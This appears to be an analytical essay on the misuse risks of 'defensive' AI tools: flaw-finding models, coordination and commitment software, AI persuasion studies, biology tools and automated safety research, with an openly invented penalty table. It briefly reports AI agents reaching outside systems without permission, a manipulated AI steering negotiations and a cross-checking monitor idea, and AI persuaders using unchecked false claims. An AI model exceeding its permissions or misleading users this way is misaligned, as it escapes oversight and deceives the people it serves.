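Maintainers and attackers both need to know where a program goes wrong, whether to fix it or to exploit it, so a tool that finds flaws can help either. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. It also turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, and Mozilla used the same model to repair the browser.

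Whether a flaw-finding tool helps defenders or attackers more depends largely on how long users take to install the repairs. Suppose defenders find 100 flaws in a program, and each week attackers with a similar tool find 5% of those they haven't yet found. Attackers will have found about five of the flaws if users install all the repairs after one week, and about 64 if users take 20 weeks. Publishing the repairs can make things worse for slow users, because attackers can study the repairs to find the flaws. If that takes a week, attackers have 19 weeks to use all 100 flaws against users who take 20 weeks to update.

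A better flaw-finder mostly helps people who install updates quickly, so a funder who wants to protect everyone else should also pay for installing fixes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly argues for spending on patching, and criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also suggests detecting break-ins from unusual behaviour, which can work even when nobody knows which flaw the attacker used. Such a detector would be less useful to attackers than a flaw-finder, though they could practise evading it.

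Criminals aren't the only concern, since several developers disclosed in 2026 that their own AI agents had reached outside systems without permission.

### Coordination for cartels and coups

Forethought calls its design sketch of coordination tools "defense-favoured" because it thinks speeding up such tools indiscriminately is risky. It worries that companies could use them to fix prices, criminals to organise, small groups to plot coups, and AI companies to collude against the rest of society. Much of the problem comes from confidentiality, which rivals need in order to tell a mediator what they would really accept, but which conspirators need too.

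Small groups with clear shared interests already organise more easily than large groups do. Cheap coordination tools could narrow that gap if everyone had them. But negotiating on behalf of thousands of people may need a lot of computing power, and Forethought expects that by default the tools might help wealthy users most.

Tools for making binding commitments pose a different danger, because software that releases a payment when goods arrive could also carry out a threat. Suppose a large company demands $10 million from a supplier and threatens a boycott that would cost the supplier $20 million and the company itself $5 million. The supplier can refuse and expect no boycott, because by then a boycott would only lose the company money. But if software will start the boycott automatically when the supplier refuses, and nobody can stop it, the supplier is better off paying.

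The supplier could protect itself by committing first never to pay, so both sides have a reason to commit quickly. If both commit, the boycott goes ahead and they lose $25 million between them. Forethought warned of this kind of race in its March 2025 memo, but there governments might make the threats, and the harm might be much worse than a boycott.

Forethought recommends choosing safer designs. It sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation, where AI helps a group find points of agreement in the open, or in widely available "charter tech", software that studies an organisation's rules and predicts how people might abuse them. Wide availability matters because if only a few people had the software, they could search a constitution for loopholes to exploit before others could find and close them.

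Some tools have no obviously safe design. Forethought would like AI to introduce people who could benefit from working together, which requires information about what they want. Companies and governments can use that information for surveillance if many people can see it, but if nobody can, criminals can find partners unobserved. Forethought isn't sure how to resolve this.

It also argues that someone will build coordination tools anyway, probably with less care, so careful builders should start early. That is a good reason to influence how the tools are designed, but a weaker reason to speed up their development, since builders can make a tool safer without finishing it sooner. Forethought calls the overall balance an open question.

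A reader of the sketch also warned that using AI systems to negotiate, settle disputes and monitor agreements would give a hostile or manipulated AI a lot of influence. A reply, apparently from one of the authors, suggested running older, cheaper models alongside the main system and investigating any disagreements. This might catch a manipulated system, unless the attacker had fooled the older models too.

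### Persuasion with true and false claims

Epistemic tools give people facts and arguments, which is also how AI persuades them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a human or AI persuader. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

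| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The comparison was fair to the debaters, who included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them used a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results.

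The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot inaccuracy. The share of false claims barely correlated with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

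This is a reason to doubt that users will notice when an AI adviser misleads them. It also strengthens the case for automatic fact-checking, because a machine could check 37 claims in the time a person needs to look up one or two.

AI could also change what people did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Professional canvassers raised it by only 6.6 pence, although their firm had raised money for the charity for years.

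Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid studies, and few voters would give a campaign 15 minutes. One conversation is therefore unlikely to give anyone lasting power, but an assistant that people consult every day has many more chances to influence them.

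Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns and governments might get the most persuasive systems first. Even if everyone had the same access, developers could decide which positions their models would argue for. Wide access could also spread influence, because cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer rivals.

Among epistemic tools, the danger is greater for conversational advisers than for forecasting systems that publish probabilities. Anyone can score a published forecast later, but an adviser can choose different facts for each user, and outsiders may never see the conversation.

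### Recognising and designing in biology

Biological screening and detection tools can recognise dangerous things without giving their users new designs. A model that designs proteins or genomes has to produce new designs, and the same ability that helps one researcher make a treatment might help someone else make a weapon. A roadmap that puts all of these tools under "biosecurity" groups together very different risks.

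Screening and detection still need some precautions. Someone who could query a screening program freely might learn what it misses, so suppliers have a reason to limit queries. A government might also identify travellers from the samples collected from them. But these problems seem much easier to contain than the risks of a widely available tool for designing pathogens.

IFP's reason for restricting some biological applications, that defences would reach people too slowly, doesn't apply to detection, which gives those defences more time.

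### Speeding up AI itself

In its appendices, Forethought accepts that work on a defensive application might bring powerful AI closer, and that this would be a drawback. It argues that for many well-chosen applications this effect is tiny compared with the benefit. Where the effect is larger, Forethought would compare the value of having the application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be after a delay.

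The reply works well for negotiation tools, because developers learn little about building stronger models from a system that finds better deals. Pathogen detection also looks safe, since much of the work is collecting and preparing samples. Software repair is closer to AI research because AI developers write a lot of code. A service that tests and delivers patches would help them only slightly, but a much better general programming model could help them a lot.

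Automated safety research is hard to keep defensive, because a system that can plan, run and interpret experiments can do so whether the aim is to make a model safer or more capable. Suppose extra effort brings automated safety research forward by six months, but the same methods bring dangerous AI forward by three. Safety research still gains three months on dangerous AI, but there is three months less to complete every other defence. A programme to secure power stations that would have finished two months before dangerous AI arrived would now finish a month after it.

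Forethought acknowledges this kind of spillover but doesn't estimate its size. It adds that the downsides of holding back will grow as AI applications affect more of what matters. That could justify automating safety research even with a large spillover, but people who expect other defences to provide most of the protection would agree only if the spillover were smaller.

### Who should have the strongest tools?

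AI developers give vetted defenders a head start with their best hacking models, but it may be short. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by the Stimson Center, estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) suggests that defenders had already lost part of their lead by May. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available, was comparably capable, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Aisle's result is weaker evidence, because repeating a discovery can be easier than making it.

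Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. If he is right, restrictions, including safeguards built into a public model, can only delay the most capable attackers, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders get done in that time. A browser company can fix its product and send the update to millions of people within days. A hospital that needs a year to replace a system gains much less, even if the system's maker has early access to the model.

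Buterin objects more to limits on who may use a model than to limits on what it can do, and events in June 2026 support his worry. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. When a request looked risky, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic disclosed the switch to users except when they seemed to be using the answers to train other models. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too.

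On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House then barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic found the rule so complicated to comply with that it withdrew both products entirely. The government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, so the Stimson Center worries that officials could use safety rules to punish companies they dislike. By October Anthropic was widening access again, but customers had learned that a single government could cut them off almost immediately.

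Limiting what models can do also hinders defenders. When Moonshot AI left advanced hacking skills out of its training data, with Buterin's approval, it made its model less useful both to criminals and to volunteers looking for flaws in their own code.

The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It mainly objects that restricting access takes money and attention away from patching, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to patching. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) is also wary of concentrated power, but doesn't expect good results from either tight restriction or wide distribution if taken to an extreme.

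The case for restricting access is strongest when a capability is new and defenders can use the head start to install fixes. Setting an end date in advance would answer part of Buterin's objection, because the people in charge would have to justify any extension. Biological design tools may need longer restrictions, since biological defences take years to put in place. Restricting access could do the most harm in the case of persuasion, because it could leave a small approved group with the most persuasive system, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues fear. Accuracy rules that applied to every user would work better there.

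### How a misuse penalty changes the order

The earlier timing model calculated how much a speed-up would raise the chance of having a working defence when a threat arrives. Subtracting a misuse penalty from that gain accounts for the chance that the speed-up will cause an equally serious harm. In the table below, the gains for pathogen detection, confidential negotiation and software repair come from that model's 24-month case. The other figures are new, and all of them are invented.

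| Tool | Gain, in percentage points | Main misuse concern | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated safety research | 15.0 | Faster AI | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Pathogen detection | 12.5 | Surveillance | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| Confidential negotiation | 6.7 | Power for a small group | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Public facilitation | 4.0 | Manipulated summaries | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Software repair | 2.1 | Use by attackers | 0.2 | 1.9 |

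The rows are in order of gain. Including the penalties moves pathogen detection ahead of automated safety research and drops confidential negotiation from third to last. Software repair has a small penalty because the speed-up gives attackers who misuse the tool only an extra month with it. A funder could reduce the penalty further by paying for finished patches and their installation instead of another tool that finds flaws.

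Pathogen detection overtakes safety research only if the penalty for safety research exceeds three points. The ranking also depends heavily on how bad the threats are. If losing control of AI would be twice as bad as the pandemic, the net gain from safety research doubles to 18 points, and safety research returns to first place.

The penalty also affects which version of a tool to build. Confidential negotiation has a larger gain than public facilitation because rivals can reveal more in private, but it scores higher overall only if its penalty is below 3.2 points. Builders might keep it that low by serving only talks that the parties have publicly announced. The parties' offers would stay secret, but the service would be much less useful for planning a coup.
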